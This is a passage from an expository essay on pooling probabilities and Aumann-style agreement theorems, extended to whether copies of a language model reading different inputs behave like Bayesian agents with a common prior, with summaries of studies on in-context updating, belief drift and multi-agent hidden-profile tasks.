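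P(y | x₁, x₂) ∝ P(y) × P(x₁ | y) × P(x₂ | y),

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling to sum to 1". By Bayes' rule, P(x₁ | y) is Q₁(y) × P(x₁) / P(y), and the same holds for Bob. P(x₁) and P(x₂) do not depend on y, so they disappear in the rescaling and leave

P(y | x₁, x₂) ∝ Q₁(y) × Q₂(y) / P(y).

Both posteriors include the prior, so multiplying them counts it twice, and dividing by P(y) removes the extra copy. For n agents, the divisor is P(y)ⁿ⁻¹.

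On a yes-or-no question, the rule multiplies the two agents' odds and divides by the prior odds. Suppose the prior is 0.5 and both agents now assign the claim a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. The combined odds are 16 to 1, or a probability of about 0.94. If the prior were 0.9 instead, the same two opinions would mean that both agents had seen evidence against the claim, and the rule would lower their probability to about 0.64.

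The most common mistake is to use this rule when the data are not independent. If Alice and Bob are both at 0.8 because they saw the same instrument reading, their combined probability should also be 0.8. The error grows quickly with the number of agents. If ten people all reach 0.8 after reading the same newspaper article, they have only the evidence of one article, but multiplying their odds gives about a million to one.

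If the agents share some data s and each have private data that are conditionally independent given y and s, the divisor should be P(y | s) instead of P(y). Suppose a scan that both doctors have read raises the probability of a disease from 0.5 to 0.7, and each doctor's own examination then raises it to 0.8. Each doctor's odds are 4, so the product is 16. Dividing 16 by 7/3, the odds after the scan, gives about 6.9, or a probability of 0.87. Dividing by the prior odds of 1 would count the scan twice and give 0.94.

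The rule can also fail to use evidence. When Alice and Bob have each seen one switch of the staircase light, the rule returns 1/2, although the two switch positions together determine whether the light is on. Anyone who combines posteriors therefore has to know which causal structure connects the data.

When the supports are disjoint, Q₁(y) × Q₂(y) is zero for every y. The products cannot be rescaled to sum to 1, so the rule does not produce a probability distribution.

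### Averaging the posteriors

People who do not know the prior, or how the data are connected, often take an average instead. A linear average adds the probabilities, using weights that sum to 1:

α₁Q₁(y) + α₂Q₂(y).

A geometric average uses the weights as exponents and rescales the result with a constant c:

c × Q₁(y)^α₁ × Q₂(y)^α₂.

The table compares the methods, with equal weights for both averages. The prior is even in every row.

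| Alice and Bob | Linear average | Geometric average | Product over prior | Shared data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8, from the same reading | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 and 0.8, from independent readings | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 1/2 and 1/2, from one light switch each | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 or 1 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (0, 1/2, 1/2), from finding c and a empty | (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
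| (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (0, 0, 1) | (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) | none | none | none |

*Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2020) compares both averages with the answer an agent would reach by treating everybody's opinions as data and conditioning on them. Linear averaging almost always gives a different answer. If Alice has correctly ruled out a box, anyone who hears this should rule it out as well, but a linear average still gives it some probability unless Bob has ruled it out too. Baccelli and Stewart cite earlier proofs, including one by Dawid and colleagues, that a linear average with positive weights can match conditioning on the agents' probabilities for an event only if the agents are certain to report the same probability. A linear average also stays within the range of the opinions it combines, so it cannot turn two opinions of 0.8 into 0.94.

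Geometric averaging matches conditioning under strict assumptions. The agents need a common prior with full support, and everyone must know what each of them might have learned. Their data must be true and must only rule out possibilities. Each agent must also report a full distribution, not just the probability of one event.

The proof is short. If every agent still considers a possibility open, each assigns it the prior probability divided by a constant. Raising these probabilities to the agents' weights, which sum to 1, and multiplying the results gives the prior probability times another constant. Any other possibility gets probability zero from at least one agent, so its product is zero. The result is the prior conditioned on everything the agents know, whatever the weights. Baccelli and Stewart also allow negative weights, but this part of the theorem needs a correction, because zero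 can't be raised to a negative power.

In one example, there are four equally likely possibilities, numbered 1 to 4. Alice narrows them down to 1, 2 and 3, and Bob to 1 and 4. Alice then gives "1 or 3" a probability of 2/3, and Bob gives it 1/2. The geometric average of their distributions gives it a probability of 1, because possibility 1 is the only one that neither has ruled out.

Under these assumptions, however, averaging adds little. If everyone knows what Alice might have learned, and her distribution covers every possible combination of answer and data, its support shows exactly what she learned, so the agents have already shared their data. Baccelli and Stewart themselves call the requirement a low bar, but linear averaging still fails to meet it.

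Their theorem does not cover opinions about the hypotheses alone, where geometric averaging can move a probability in the wrong direction. Suppose the prior over three hypotheses is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), Alice holds (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) and Bob holds (1/4, 1/2, 1/4). If their data are conditionally independent, each has separate evidence against the first hypothesis, and the product rule lowers its probability from 1/4 to 1/5. The geometric average raises it from 1/4 to about 0.26.

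An advantage of geometric averaging is that it gives the same result whether new evidence arrives before or after the averaging. Suppose Alice assigns probability 0.8 to the answer being yes and Bob assigns 0.2, and both then see data that are four times as probable if the answer is yes as if it is no. Geometric averaging gives 0.8 in either order. Linear averaging gives 0.8 if the agents average first and 0.72 if they update first.

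Linear averaging needs only one number from each agent, and one agent's mistaken zero does not by itself make the average zero. When Bob misread the label on box b and wrongly ruled out a, the geometric average would have made b certain, while the linear average would still have left a with a probability of 1/4. Linear averaging is also correct for an outsider who thinks that exactly one of Alice and Bob is competent, and who weights each one's answer by the probability that he or she is the competent one.

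### Exchanging opinions

Alice can also treat Bob's probability as evidence about what he has seen. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal.

In Aumann's model, each agent's possible data divide the possible cases into cells, and the agent learns which cell contains the truth. Both agents know both sets of cells, and both condition the common prior on what they learn. Something is common knowledge if it holds throughout a set of cases C that contains the truth and consists of whole cells for Alice and also of whole cells for Bob. The smallest such set contains the cell Alice has learned, every cell of Bob's that overlaps it, every cell of Alice's that overlaps those, and so on. Alice knows whatever holds throughout her cell, she knows that Bob knows whatever holds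 throughout all of his cells that overlap it, and so on.

Now suppose that throughout C, Alice gives event A a probability of q₁ and Bob gives it q₂. In each of Alice's cells, the probability that A occurs is q₁ times the probability of the cell. Adding these up over her cells in C gives

P(A and C) = q₁ × P(C).

Adding over Bob's cells gives P(A and C) = q₂ × P(C). Since P(C) is above zero, q₁ and q₂ are equal.

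Two agents can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. In an example adapted from Aumann, a prize is equally likely to be in any of four boxes, a, b, c and d. It is in a. Alice learns only that it is in a or b, and Bob learns only that it is not in d. Alice assigns probability 1/2 to the prize being in an end box, a or d, and Bob assigns 1/3. Alice knows Bob's probability because she has ruled out d. Bob knows Alice's because she would assign 1/2 whether the prize was in the first two boxes or the last two. But Bob thinks the prize might be in c, and if it were, Alice would not know whether his probability was 1/3 or 1. Their probabilities are therefore not common knowledge.

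If they now state their opinions in turn, they will agree. Alice says 1/2, and Bob learns nothing from this. Bob says 1/3, which makes it common knowledge that the prize is not in d. Alice says 1/2 again. If the prize had been in c, she would have known this after hearing Bob and said 0, so Bob rules out c and moves to 1/2.

*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) proves that this back-and-forth procedure always ends in agreement if the agents have a common prior and each has finitely many cells. Each announcement either publicly rules out some cases or changes nothing. Because there are finitely many cells, the announcements must eventually stop ruling anything out. Both opinions are then common knowledge, so by Aumann's theorem they are equal.

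The agents may repeat the same conflicting opinions many times before they agree. For any number n, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis can construct a case in which both agents repeat themselves for n − 1 steps and then agree at step n. In *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023), a dialogue therefore ends only when neither agent will ever change their mind again.

You also can't tell from an agent's opinion how much evidence it is based on. Suppose Alice and Bob consider every bias of a coin equally likely and want to predict the next toss. If Alice has seen one head and Bob one tail, she gives heads a probability of 2/3 and he gives it 1/3. Aumann points out that they would give the same probabilities if she had seen three heads and a tail and he had seen three tails and a head. Suppose Alice has seen those four tosses and hears Bob's 1/3. She will move to 4/7 if she assumes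 he has seen one toss, and to 1/2 if she assumes he has seen four. The procedure still leads to agreement, but the agents need a prior over how many tosses each might have seen.

### Agreement that leaves evidence unshared

Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in private. Whatever Alice rolls, she assigns a probability of 1/6 to Bob having rolled the same number, and Bob reasons in the same way. Their agreement is common knowledge before either of them speaks, so they learn nothing by telling each other "1/6", however often they repeat it. But if both rolled a six and they tell each other what they rolled, they will both immediately raise the probability to 1.

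*Agreeing to agree*, by Lehrer and Samet, examines when agents with a common prior can have common knowledge that their posteriors for an event coincide. This is possible exactly when some finite set of cases meets two conditions. First, in every case in the set, it is common knowledge that the agents cannot tell whether the event occurred. Second, this remains true when the set itself becomes common knowledge. The 36 possible results of the two dice form such a set, because neither agent can tell from one die whether the numbers match.

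Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that cases like the dice are rare in a mathematical sense. With probability 1, their procedure takes the agents in one step to the posterior they would have reached by sharing their data. For example, if the dice are slightly loaded, so that the six faces have probabilities of 16.4%, 16.5%, 16.6%, 16.7%, 16.8% and 17.0%, Alice's probability of a match reveals what she rolled. But she has to state it precisely. If she rounds to a whole percentage, "17%" fits at least four of the six faces. People usually round much more than this, so the result is not much reassurance in practice.

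Exchanging opinions can also leave agents unsure whether their opinions rest on the same evidence. Suppose there are two independent instruments, each right 80% of the time, and Alice and Bob each toss a coin to choose which one to read. Both start at 0.5, see "yes" and move to 0.8. They already agree, but after stating their opinions they both move to 0.857, because Bob's reading may have come from the same instrument as Alice's. Their new opinion is common knowledge, so the procedure ends. If they told each other which instrument they had read, they would move to 0.8 if it was the same one and 0.94 if it was not.

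### Disagreement despite a common prior

People who respect each other often know exactly how far apart they are and stay there. Aumann considered whether this is evidence that they have different priors. He thought it was inconclusive, because each might suspect the other of a systematic bias. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, shows how much the theorem depends on excluding such suspicions. Having the same prior is not enough. The agents must also have common knowledge of four things:

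- which prior they share;
- that both update by conditioning;
- that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it;
- that both update only on true propositions.

Lederman relaxes each assumption in turn and finds a case where two agents share a prior and have common knowledge of their opinions, but still disagree.

We can picture his first case with a die. Alice learns whether the number is 1 or 2, 3 or 4, or 5 or 6, and Bob learns whether it is at most 3. Each then assigns a probability to the number being even. The number is 1, and both have a prior of 1/6 for each face. Alice's probability is 1/2, as it would be after any roll, and Bob's is 1/3. If Bob had the same prior after a roll above 3, his probability would be 2/3, so his opinion would reveal which half the number was in. But suppose that after such a roll he would have had a different prior, with 5 four times as probable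 as 4 or 6. His probability would then be 1/3 as well, so his opinion reveals nothing about the roll. The agents actually have the same prior, but this is not common knowledge, so they stay at 1/2 and 1/3.

In another case, Clarisse looks at a distant rectangle and cannot distinguish sizes within 0.6 cm of each other. Walter sees nothing. In all eight equally likely outcomes, Clarisse gives probability 1/2 to the claim that the rectangle has one of the extreme sizes, and Walter gives it 5/8. In some outcomes, Clarisse knows something without knowing that she knows it, which is enough to make the theorem fail.

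In the most ordinary case, one agent is correctly certain of a claim, but the other stays unsure because it thinks the first would be certain even if the claim were false. Each knows what the other thinks, and neither has learned anything false.

Lederman accepts that some of the finite examples feel artificial, and that common knowledge of rationality would rule out the case in which someone might not update by conditioning. Describing the data more cautiously can often fix the case of possible mistakes. Someone who conditions on "the thermometer reads 3 degrees", rather than "it is 3 degrees", has learned something true even if the thermometer is broken. The likelihoods then account for a possible fault, and Aumann's theorem applies again. But this requires the agents to agree on how probable a fault is, which two people who distrust each other's instruments usually don't.

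Alice and Bob can therefore have a lasting, open disagreement even if they share the same prior. Alice may doubt Bob's data or his reasoning, even when he has made no mistake.

### Nearly common knowledge

Exact common knowledge is hard to achieve because messages get lost or misheard. Monderer and Samet showed in 1989 that agents still nearly agree if they have a sufficiently strong common belief about each other's opinions. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian, 2026) extended results of this kind to general probability spaces, including continuous ones.

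They allow for two kinds of error, δ and ε. Take a set of cases B. For each agent, there must be a set that the agent can recognise from their own data and that differs from B by at most a fraction δ of B's probability. The agents' opinions must also be q₁ and q₂ in all but a fraction ε of B. If 3δ + 2ε is at most 1, then

|q₁ − q₂| ≤ (2δ + ε) / (1 + δ).

When both errors are zero, this is Aumann's theorem. The opinions can differ by at most about 0.03 when both errors are 0.01, and by at most about 0.27 when both are 0.1.

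The four-box example illustrates the bound. Let B be all four cases, which both agents can trivially recognise, so δ is 0. The opinions are 1/2 and 1/3 unless the prize is in d, so ε is 1/4. The bound is therefore 1/4, and the actual gap is 1/6.

Pawlowitsch and colleagues also cover opinions that are known only within a range. If Alice and Bob have a common prior, and it is common knowledge that her probability lies in one range and his in another, the two ranges must overlap. For example, it cannot be common knowledge that Alice's probability is between 0.6 and 0.7 while Bob's is between 0.3 and 0.4. The theorem can therefore be used for people who round their opinions.

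### The cost of agreement

Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that two agents with a common prior can bring their beliefs within a gap g of each other, with a probability of failure of at most r, by exchanging on the order of 1/(r × g²) messages. Ignoring a constant factor, that is about a thousand messages for a gap of 0.1 and a 10% chance of failure, and about a million for a gap of 0.01 and a 1% chance. The number does not depend on how many possibilities there are. Aaronson concluded that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement, and that people who keep disagreeing should look at where their priors came from.

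Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, drops the common prior, because a person and an AI system cannot be expected to start with the same one for every task. For two agents and one task with D possible states, the bound becomes

D + 1/(g² × r²),

again up to a constant factor. With a gap of 0.1 and a 10% chance of failure, the second term is about ten thousand. D can be far larger, because each further yes-or-no question about the task doubles it. The cost also rises steeply with the number of agents. In Nayebi's bound for larger groups, the second term grows with the seventh power of that number, so doubling the group multiplies it by 128.

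These are upper bounds, so a better procedure might need fewer messages. But Nayebi also gives a lower bound, and concludes from it that no procedure can avoid the slowdown when the number of tasks or agents is exponentially large. Agents also need time to interpret each other's opinions, because they have to work out which data could have led to an opinion. For agents with limited computing power and noisy messages, Nayebi finds that the time needed grows exponentially with the number of states, agents and tasks.

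Two agents with different priors cannot reach agreement merely by learning what the other has seen. If neither has any data, they have nothing to report, and their opinions remain as far apart as their priors. Nayebi's approach relies on the further result that the agents can find a common prior with high probability, however far apart they begin. To agree in this way, at least one of them has to change their prior.

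### When no possibility is left for both

Suppose again that Alice has found c empty and holds (1/2, 1/2, 0), while Bob reports seeing the prize in c and holds (0, 0, 1). The product rule and the geometric average are undefined here, because every location has probability zero for one of the two agents. The linear average is (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), but neither agent could reach it by conditioning.

Exchanging opinions does not help them agree either. In Lederman's starkest example, two agents start by giving each of two possibilities a probability of 1/2. One then becomes certain of the first and the other becomes certain of the second, so at least one has accepted something false. Each knows the other's opinion, and nothing either could say would change the other's mind.

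No new evidence can bring such agents to agreement, so at least one of them has to revise a prior, a likelihood or a piece of data they had accepted. If Bob realises that he was looking at a different set of boxes, he can withdraw his observation and go back to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). He then updates on Alice's report and reaches (1/2, 1/2, 0).

If neither will withdraw an observation, they can both accept that observations are sometimes wrong. Suppose they agree that Alice overlooks a prize 4% of the time, and that Bob always notices a prize but sees one in an empty box 0.5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the likelihood of both reports is 0.005 if the prize is in a or b and 0.04 if it is in c. Both agents then update again from the common prior and reach (0.1, 0.1, 0.8).

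Both repairs require a record of how the agents reached their beliefs. Alice cannot tell from (1/2, 1/2, 0) how probable c was before she ruled it out, so she needs her original prior and her observations to start again. If her original prior already gave c probability zero, she has no observation to withdraw and has to choose a new prior.

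## Copies of an AI system that read different inputs

Alice could start again from her original prior only if she still had it. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, is easier to restart. It uses a long list of numbers, called weights, to turn a text into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). Reading a text doesn't change the weights, so opening a new conversation returns the model to its state before it read the text.

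Now suppose that Alice and Bob are two copies of one language model. Alice reads the first half of a patient's file, Bob reads the second half, and each gives a probability that the patient has a certain disease. They resemble two agents with the same prior and different data, but how closely depends mostly on whether the model updates its probabilities by conditioning when it reads something new.

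### Senses of "the same AI"

People call two AI systems "the same" for several reasons. *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* distinguishes having identical weights from sharing a pretraining run, the long first stage of training. Two models from one run can have different weights if developers trained them further in different ways. Two instances can also share a context (the text they have read so far), the intermediate numbers computed from it, or a bank of notes that both can search.

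When two copies of an AI system disagree, their identical weights are the candidate for a common prior, and each copy's context is its data. If two copies, Alice and Bob, branch off from one conversation, they share all the data from before the branch. If Bob can search Alice's notes, some of his data come from hers, so their data should not be counted as independent evidence.

The essay also discusses whether two instances had the same role in training. Developers may train one model both to argue a side in debates and to judge them. The model may then answer the same question differently depending on which role the prompt suggests. A fair comparison therefore gives both copies the same instructions and varies only the evidence.

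### One prior, random answers

In *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?*, Konigsberg asks whether Aumann's theorem applies to language models. He accepts that copies with identical weights come about as close to having a common prior as non-Bayesian systems could, because they give the same output probabilities for the same input.

Two copies that assign the same probabilities can still give different answers, because a model usually draws its tokens at random. If both give "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3, they will contradict each other 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time, even with identical inputs. A test for disagreement should therefore compare the copies' probabilities rather than single answers. If the model reasons in writing before it answers, each run may follow a different argument and end at a different probability, so the test has to average over many runs.

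A more serious problem is that a model's answers to related questions may be inconsistent with each other. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models for the probabilities of future events, such as a film scoring 95% or higher on a review site. They checked whether the answers followed three rules: two descriptions of one event should get the same probability, the probabilities of a full set of alternatives should sum to 1, and a broader event should be at least as probable as a narrower one it includes.

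For almost every combination of model and rule, more than half the sets of answers broke the rule when each question was asked in a separate chat. When all the questions were asked in one chat, the failure rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

Each separate chat is a copy that has read only its own question, so the probabilities the copies state often do not fit a single distribution. Randomness could explain some of this inconsistency, since two answers that each vary by a few points will rarely match exactly. Filbry and colleagues suggest that the chats share no lasting representation, and that the models can apply the rules of probability when they see their earlier answers.

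### Whether a copy has beliefs

Konigsberg thinks Aumann's theorem fails for language models for a more basic reason, which is that they have no beliefs. A model's probabilities are about strings of tokens, not about the world as beliefs are. It may write "the probability of rain is 70%" only because that is a likely continuation of the text. When evidence arrives, the model computes a new output from a longer input instead of revising an earlier belief, as a believer would. Beliefs also belong to someone for whom they mean something and fit together.

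He therefore calls the divergence between models "pseudo-disagreement". It comes from random sampling or from differences between the functions that turn inputs into outputs. Another model's different answer is then evidence only about the models, not about the question.

One objection is that researchers have found patterns inside language models that track whether statements are true. Konigsberg replies that a thermometer tracks the temperature without believing it is cold, and that training can separate what a model represents internally from what it writes.

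His argument works well for copies with identical prompts. If the two copies that contradict each other 42% of the time have read the same text, neither has evidence the other lacks. But his formal definition of pseudo-disagreement compares outputs for the same input, and Alice and Bob have different halves of a file. Two identical thermometers in different rooms may show different temperatures, and we can learn about the rooms from the difference whether or not thermometers have beliefs. In the same way, if Alice's half leads to 0.9 and Bob's to 0.2, a doctor has a reason to read both halves.

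Computing each answer afresh is also consistent with conditioning, because a Bayesian who conditions the original prior on all the data at once reaches the same posterior as one who updates after every observation.

The tests in this field need only numbers that obey the rules of probability and change with the data as Bayes' rule requires. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) get these numbers by calculating the probability of each option in a multiple-choice question directly from the model's output. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) have a second model read the first model's reasoning and rate the first model's confidence between 0 and 1. They call this rating an expressed belief and leave open whether models believe things as people do.

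### How improbable counts as impossible

A standard language model gives each token i a score z_i and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j), with the sum running over all tokens.

Language models compute token probabilities using exponentials, which are always positive, so every token gets some probability unless rounding or a developer's cut-off reduces it to zero. Two copies' token probabilities will therefore pass the support-intersection test whatever the copies have read. A model can state a probability of exactly zero in words, but such zeros are no more reliable than those people give when rounding. Filbry and colleagues raised any probability below one in a million to one in a million, partly to avoid dividing by zero.

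A practical test needs a threshold ε. We can count two copies as incompatible if every possible answer has a probability below ε for at least one of them. If both condition correctly on one prior, and the cases they see follow that prior, this can happen in at most a fraction

2(m − 1)ε

of cases, where m is the number of possible answers and ε is at most 1/m.

When a copy gives an answer a probability below ε, that answer is correct in less than a fraction ε of those cases. At most m − 1 answers can have such a low probability at once, so the correct answer is among them in at most a fraction (m − 1)ε of all cases. If two copies are incompatible, at least one of them has given the correct answer a probability below ε. Adding the limits for the two copies shows that they are incompatible in at most a fraction 2(m − 1)ε of cases.

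With four possible answers and a threshold of 1%, the limit is 6%. With a threshold of one in a million, the limit is six in a million, so a single failure would be strong evidence that something is wrong. The lower threshold is useful only if the model's very small probabilities are accurate, which is hard to check.

### Whether reading amounts to conditioning

A Bayesian agent's possible posteriors must average to its prior. Mathematicians call a sequence of predictions with this property a martingale. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) used this property to test models that learn from examples in their context.

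Suppose a model reads the results of 50 coin tosses and predicts the next one. It could instead invent 25 more tosses from its own predictions and add them to its context before predicting. The invented tosses add no information about the coin. They may change the prediction in any single run, but the average prediction over many runs should equal the original one.

Falck and colleagues tested this with coins whose probability of heads was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and compared the results with a standard Bayesian model. With 25 invented tosses, most of the language models stayed within the expected range, though GPT-4 often did not. With 100, models left that range more often, but longer runs also give small errors more time to build up. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 failed clearly in the main comparison, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on short texts about patients'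 symptoms. The models are now several years old.

Kim and colleagues moved the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions by asking a model to answer the same question many times in a row. In their main example, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. A settled average is necessary but not sufficient for a martingale. The settled beliefs were also not always better. On one set of common-sense questions, Llama 3.1 8B got 78% right when asked directly but only 50% after this procedure. Starting the sequence with five answers that the model had given separately restored its accuracy to 78%.

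He and colleagues tested whether a model's beliefs change predictably as it reasons. They regressed the change in its expressed belief on its initial belief, using forecasting questions, contested opinions from an online forum and decisions about scientific papers. The slope, which they call the Martingale Score, should be zero for a Bayesian. Where one model reasoned alone, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject, so high beliefs tended to rise and low ones to fall. It averaged 0.04 for forecasting and 0.10 for the contested opinions.

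If a score of 0.10 also applied to two copies at 0.7 and 0.3, the gap of 0.4 between them would grow by about a tenth with each step of reasoning. After five steps the gap would be about 0.64, even though neither copy had received new evidence.

A positive score can occur without faulty updating. A model that starts out too cautious should, on average, move further in the direction it already leans as it considers the evidence. But this should make its forecasts more accurate, and He and colleagues found that higher scores went with worse forecasts. A positive score could also arise if the rating model rates longer arguments as more confident. Its ratings correlated well with those of two people and three other models, but a correlation would not reveal a tendency that all the raters share. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, none of the 18 scores differed significantly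 from zero.

The order of the evidence can matter too. Conditioning on the same observations gives the same posterior in any order, provided the order itself carries no information. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) compares how a language model and a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method, estimate an unknown function from a few measurements. The order of the measurements doesn't affect the Gaussian process's final state, but it can affect the language model's. Two copies of a language model could therefore disagree only because they read the same ten documents in different orders.

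Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* that the effects of evidence order measurably worsen a model's predictions, but are not enough on their own to determine whether the model is Bayesian. They use the logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Suppose a model gives the true answer a probability of 0.9 after reading the evidence in one order and 0.6 after reading it in the other. Its average loss is about 0.308. Averaging the two probabilities first gives a loss of −ln 0.75, or about 0.288. The difference of 0.02 is the average extra loss from relying on one arbitrary order. Someone comparing copies can reduce this problem by shuffling each copy's evidence several times and averaging the resulting probabilities.

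The most encouraging results are for models that reason explicitly. Filbry and colleagues invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt stated the prior, how each class behaves and the results so far, and the model gave a probability for each class. Five models strayed far from Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning. By the end, their probability for the true class was on average more than 30 percentage points below that of a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. With reasoning switched on, the three models that had this option came close to the exact posterior.

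In a harder version, where no formula gives the likelihoods, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed a simulation but made up the results. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation, and its posteriors were again nearly correct.

Models can therefore apply Bayes' rule accurately when someone gives them the prior, the likelihoods and time to calculate. A copy that reads half a patient's file has to estimate most of these numbers itself, and another copy may estimate them differently even if both calculate accurately.

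### Beliefs that move as the context grows

Copies that have been in use for a while have read a lot besides the evidence on any one question. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views before and after a task. In some tasks, two models discussed moral dilemmas or safety questions for up to ten rounds. In others, a model read long political texts or did its own research on the web, and was asked for its views on issues such as gun control. The table gives the percentage of stated beliefs that changed.

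| Model | After debate | After reading | After research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |

Grok 4 had the highest figure for reading, at 27.2%. The debates used different questions from the other two tasks, so the first column isn't directly comparable with the rest.

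A copy that changes its view after reading an argument may be conditioning correctly, because the argument may contain good evidence. Random sampling also changes some answers when the same question is asked twice with nothing in between. Still, the figures show that two copies with identical weights can hold quite different views by the time someone compares them, even if nobody meant to give them different evidence.

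Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which each action implied a view. After the debates, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its actions in 40.0% of cases but its stated beliefs in only 24.9%, while GPT-5 changed its actions less often than its stated beliefs. Two copies may therefore agree on one measure and disagree on the other, so anyone comparing them should decide beforehand which measure counts as the belief.

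Irrelevant text would make a cleaner test because it should not change a copy's probability. One could give a copy 50 pages of football results, ask it about the patient, and compare its probability with a fresh copy's. Any difference beyond random variation is a failure of conditioning.

### Copies that each hold part of the evidence

Two copies that hold different evidence can share it by talking. Psychologists study how groups of people do this using hidden-profile tasks, in which everyone knows some facts that favour a wrong option, and each member also has private facts that together favour the right one. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis that found groups spend much more time discussing shared facts than facts only one member has.

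In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) built 65 such tasks and tested 15 models on them, using groups of instances of the same model. After discussion, the groups chose the right option 30.1% of the time on average, compared with 80.7% for a single instance that had all the facts. According to *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026), each task has three options, so the groups did slightly worse than random guessing.

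The low starting point is partly by design. GPT-4.1 wrote most of the tasks, and the researchers kept those on which its instances usually failed with partial information and succeeded with full information. The design does not explain why discussion helped so little.

Before the discussion, the copies may all be reasoning correctly. Suppose options A and B start out equally probable, the shared facts favour B by 8 to 1, and each of four copies has a private fact that favours A by 3 to 1. Each copy then favours B by 8 to 3. If the private facts are conditionally independent given the answer, the combined evidence favours A by 81 to 8. Because the four copies agree, none of them has a reason to suspect that the group is wrong.

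Averaging their probabilities would leave B ahead, but the product rule, with the odds from the shared facts in the divisor, corrects the mistake. The combined odds of B to A are

(8/3)⁴ / 8³ = 8/81.

One can find the odds from the shared facts alone by starting a fifth copy and showing it only those facts. Finding these odds is usually hard with people, because nobody can forget their private information.

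As with the two light switches, the rule fails when private facts matter only in combination. In one task from Li and colleagues, a group must choose where to evacuate. One agent knows the river is just below the bridge, and another knows a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact alone rules out crossing the bridge, but together they suggest that the bridge will flood. To work this out, the agents have to share the facts, not only their beliefs about where to go.

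Li and colleagues tested several ways of getting them to do so on 18 of the tasks.

| How the agents share facts | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Another agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each gives one or two facts and an objection, for two rounds, then votes | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each posts everything it knows at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

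The last row shows that the models can use the evidence once they have it. In a separate test on three tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything raised their accuracy only to 46.7%, so an instruction is less reliable than a procedure that automatically copies the facts between agents. Discussion added 35 percentage points in groups of three but less than one in groups of seven, although the larger groups had different tasks.

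### Counting extreme splits

Burdzy and Pal's limit suggests a test of whether copies condition on one shared prior. Two agents who do so can differ by at least 1 − d on a yes-or-no question in at most a fraction 2d/(1 + d) of cases, for d below 1/2. Applying the limit to copies of a language model is an inference from their theorem, which is not about AI. The test could run as follows:

1. Choose a joint distribution for the answer and two pieces of evidence, and draw several hundred independent cases from it.
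2. In each case, give one piece of evidence to Alice and the other to Bob, with otherwise identical prompts that describe the distribution.
3. Record each copy's probability for "yes", averaged over repeated runs.
4. Count the cases in which the two probabilities differ by at least 1 − d, and compare the count with the limit.

Suppose that "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and each copy reads a report that is right 75% of the time, with independent errors. The reports conflict in 37.5% of cases. When they do, copies that condition correctly assign "yes" probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, a gap of 0.5. If the copies overreact and assign 0.95 and 0.05, they will be 0.9 apart in about 188 of 500 cases. For copies that condition correctly, the probability of a gap that large is at most 2/11, or about 91 of 500 cases, with a standard deviation of about 9. Sampling error could not plausibly explain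 the excess, so the copies cannot both be conditioning on the distribution in the prompt.

In this example we could have found the mistake without the limit, by calculating the correct posterior and comparing each copy's answer with it. The limit is more useful when nobody can calculate the posterior. Researchers could take real patient files with known diagnoses, split each file between two copies, and count how often the copies' answers are far apart. They would not need to know how probable any symptom is.

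Copies that pass may still be updating badly. If both ignore the evidence and always answer 0.5, they will always agree. Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes, which brings their answers closer together without making them more accurate. The researchers should therefore also check the copies' probabilities against the diagnoses.

An excess of splits on real files is also harder to interpret than one on invented cases, because the copies' shared prior may be wrong about these patients. One could check this by adding the actual frequencies of the disease and the symptoms to both prompts and rerunning the test. If the excess disappears, the copies can condition, and their prior was probably wrong.

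## Copies of an AI system trained further on different data

Copies that have only read different inputs become identical again in a new conversation. Further training, or fine-tuning, changes the weights, so if developers train Alice on one set of documents and Bob on another, a new conversation will not return either copy to the original model. The original weights still look like a common prior, but the new weights would be exact posteriors only if the model learned by conditioning, which language models do not do.

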